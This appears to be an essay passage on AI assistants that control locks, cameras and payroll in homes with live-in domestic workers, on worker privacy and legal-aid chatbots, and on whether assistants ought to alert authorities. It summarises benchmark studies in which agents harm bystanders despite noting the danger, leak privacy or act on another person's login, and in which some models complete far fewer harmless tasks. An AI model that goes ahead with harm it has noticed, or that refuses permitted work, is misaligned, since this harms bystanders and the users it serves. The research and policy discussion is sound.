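When an assistant gives an employer bad advice, the employer may reconsider before acting on it. But an assistant connected to the house can lock a door or change a payment immediately, then repeat the action every night or every month without being asked again. If the father tells the assistant to deduct S$300 a month and it sets no end date, it will keep taking money after the sixth month, when the helper has repaid what she owes.

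An assistant that controls devices may also have more information than one that only gives advice. Suppose it can tell that the door needs a code to open from the inside, that the helper doesn't have the code, and from the family calendar that the parents are away until Sunday. If an employer tells it to "lock everything at eleven," which sounds like a precaution against burglars, an assistant that considered only the instruction would lock the helper in alone, with no way out in a fire.

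Asking the employer to confirm would not solve this, because he gave the instruction. The assistant needs limits that he can't switch off:

- **Locks:** It can keep people out, but anyone inside must be able to leave without a code or permission.
- **Cameras:** It can show the parents their toddler, but it should not follow the helper from room to room or send an alert when she goes out.
- **Phone controls:** It can limit a child's tablet, but it should not block, track or read the helper's phone.
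- **Payroll:** It should pay wages on the due date unless a lawful deduction applies, and give every deduction a reason and an end date.

If a device fails or an instruction is unclear, the door should unlock and the worker's wages should still be paid. Overpaying her by S$50 is easy to correct later, but a missed payment could leave her unable to buy a ticket home.

### Tests of agents that can harm other people

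*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that most safety tests for agents concern harm to the person giving the instructions. It contrasts these tests with studies of smart homes, where monitoring mainly harms bystanders such as domestic workers.

A recent test, *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), resembles the locked-door example but is set in an office. It contains 600 tasks in which no single screen looks harmful. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub at 40°C, and another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C.

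General-purpose models such as DeepSeek and Qwen carried out the harmful action in 71 to 92 per cent of runs without extended reasoning and in 18 to 52 per cent with it. The range fell to between 1 and 22 per cent when the user stated the danger in the instruction. The agents had nearly always opened the relevant page, and those that reasoned often wrote down the conflict but went ahead anyway.

Claude and GPT models did far better, causing harm in at most 3.6 per cent of runs. But three of the five versions tested completed less than two-thirds of the harmless tasks, so their low harm rates came partly from doing less. GPT-6.1-sol at low effort had the best balance, causing harm in 3.6 per cent of runs and completing 83.6 per cent of harmless tasks.

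Zhou and colleagues also found that a warning stopped agents much more often when it came in the user's instruction than when they read it on a screen. In a household, an agent might therefore be more likely to stop if the employer mentions a lock than if it reads a message from the helper saying that she can't get out.

*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested agents on physical hazards in the home. In nearly half of the 1,224 episodes that ended in harm, the agent never mentioned the victim or the danger. In another 16 per cent, it noticed a danger and tried to work around it but still caused harm. For instance, Claude Fable 5.2 put medicine next to a baby while trying to avoid the child.

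When the employer wants the harmful result, the agent must refuse him as well as notice the hazard. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to this problem. Its simulated smart home has cameras and door locks, and includes a landlord who uses the devices to harass a tenant and force payment of rent. No published test appears to include a live-in worker.

### The worker as a user

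A helper who uses the family's kitchen speaker to set timers may also ask it whether her employer can keep her passport. The assistant should give her the same accurate answer about the law that it would give her employer, in a language she understands. If he has instructed the assistant to tell her that she can't leave before her contract ends, it should not do so.

Privacy is harder to provide because the account is usually the employer's. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research, notes that a shared voice assistant can reveal one person's sensitive disclosure when someone else asks about the same conversation. Deletion and access controls don't always work the same way for different users.

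Training is part of the reason. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers train most models to talk with one person, not to keep track of who may know what. The paper cites leakage rates of roughly 40 per cent when models summarised meetings between several people, even when they had explicit instructions to protect privacy.

An assistant can also use one person's instructions or login when acting for another. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026) warns that a preference stored on a shared household device may outlast the person who set it and affect someone else. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) found that agents with shared memory acted in another person's account mainly when the only login available belonged to someone other than the user. The problem nearly disappeared when the user's own login was also available. Giving the helper her own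 profile would therefore reduce some errors, but it would protect her privacy only if her employer couldn't open it.

Before the worker gives details, the assistant should warn her that the device's owner may be able to see her questions and suggest that she use her own phone. Speaking this warning aloud in the kitchen could itself expose her, so a shared device should also have a guest mode that stores nothing. If the father asks what she has been asking about, the assistant should decline to tell him. He may need to know whether she gave the toddler medicine, but they can record that in a shared care log.

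Accurate information can improve a worker's position. *Facilitating Worker Mobility* (Shrestha and Yang, 2015) reports a trial among Filipino domestic workers in Singapore, in which information about their right to change jobs led to better conditions, including better hours. The Hong Kong campaigns did much less for workers, who already knew many of their rights and often regarded mistreatment as an unavoidable part of the job. Information probably helps most when it shows a worker something she can do.

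Some tools are built for workers and don't depend on an employer's account. Migrasia, a Hong Kong organisation that works against forced labour, launched the chatbot PoBot in 2024 with support from the law firm Linklaters. The Day After AI's *AI Chatbot 'PoBot' Expands Legal Aid for Hong Kong Migrant Domestic Workers* reports that PoBot answers questions in English, Tagalog and Indonesian about employers, agencies and lenders. The chatbot refers cases involving violence or emotional distress to human caseworkers. It had handled more than 1,800 interactions by April 2025, but Migrasia had not published details of the chatbot's security.

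Ask Aya is a chatbot for domestic workers in the United States. Fast Company's *'Dignity-driven AI'?*, which appears to describe the same tool, presents it as a way for nannies, cleaners and home carers to negotiate better pay and protections. One cleaner told the magazine that an employer had fired her without paying her last week's wages, and that the police had told her to find a lawyer, which she couldn't afford.

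Neither tool appears to have a published evaluation. The number of interactions shows that people use PoBot, but not whether its answers are correct or whether anyone recovers unpaid wages. Lawyers could check a sample of answers, and caseworkers could ask users a few weeks later what happened when they acted on the answers.

### Alerting the authorities

Suppose an employer writes that he hit his helper last night, that she is bleeding, and that he has locked her in her room. The assistant should tell him to unlock the door and call an ambulance. If he refuses, the assistant has a strong reason to alert someone else, because she may have no phone and perhaps nobody else knows what has happened.

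Most messages are far less clear, and even a fairly accurate screening system would raise many false alarms. Suppose a company screens 100,000 conversations with employers, of which 1,000 involve a worker in serious danger. If the system catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it produces 900 correct alerts and 4,950 false ones. If human reviewers then dismiss nine in ten of the false alerts but also two in ten of the correct ones, 720 correct alerts and 495 false ones remain. The figures are invented, but they show that review can remove most false alerts and still send the police to hundreds of innocent families.

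Even a correct alert can make the worker lose her job and her right to stay in the country. She might have preferred to collect her wages or speak to a charity first, but nobody has asked her. Employers who expect to be reported will also stop describing what they do, so the assistant will lose the chance to correct them.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers examine conversations in which users plan to harm others, and that it may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. Anthropic has committed to reporting cases in which minors are at imminent risk of sexual abuse or exploitation. Neither policy would normally cover an adult helper whose employer is holding her passport and wages.

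In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to rule out, for now, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could have serious consequences, and that society has not set up support for such reports.

It seems right to leave the decision to people while the signs are ambiguous. When a life is in immediate danger, trained staff at the company should be able to contact the emergency services, and should tell them that the worker's immigration status may depend on the suspect. When the user is an adult worker, the choice should normally be hers. The assistant can explain what each authority is likely to do and suggest starting with a workers' charity, which has no power to deport her. It can also help her record dates and unpaid amounts, and remind her to keep the record where her employer can't find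 it.
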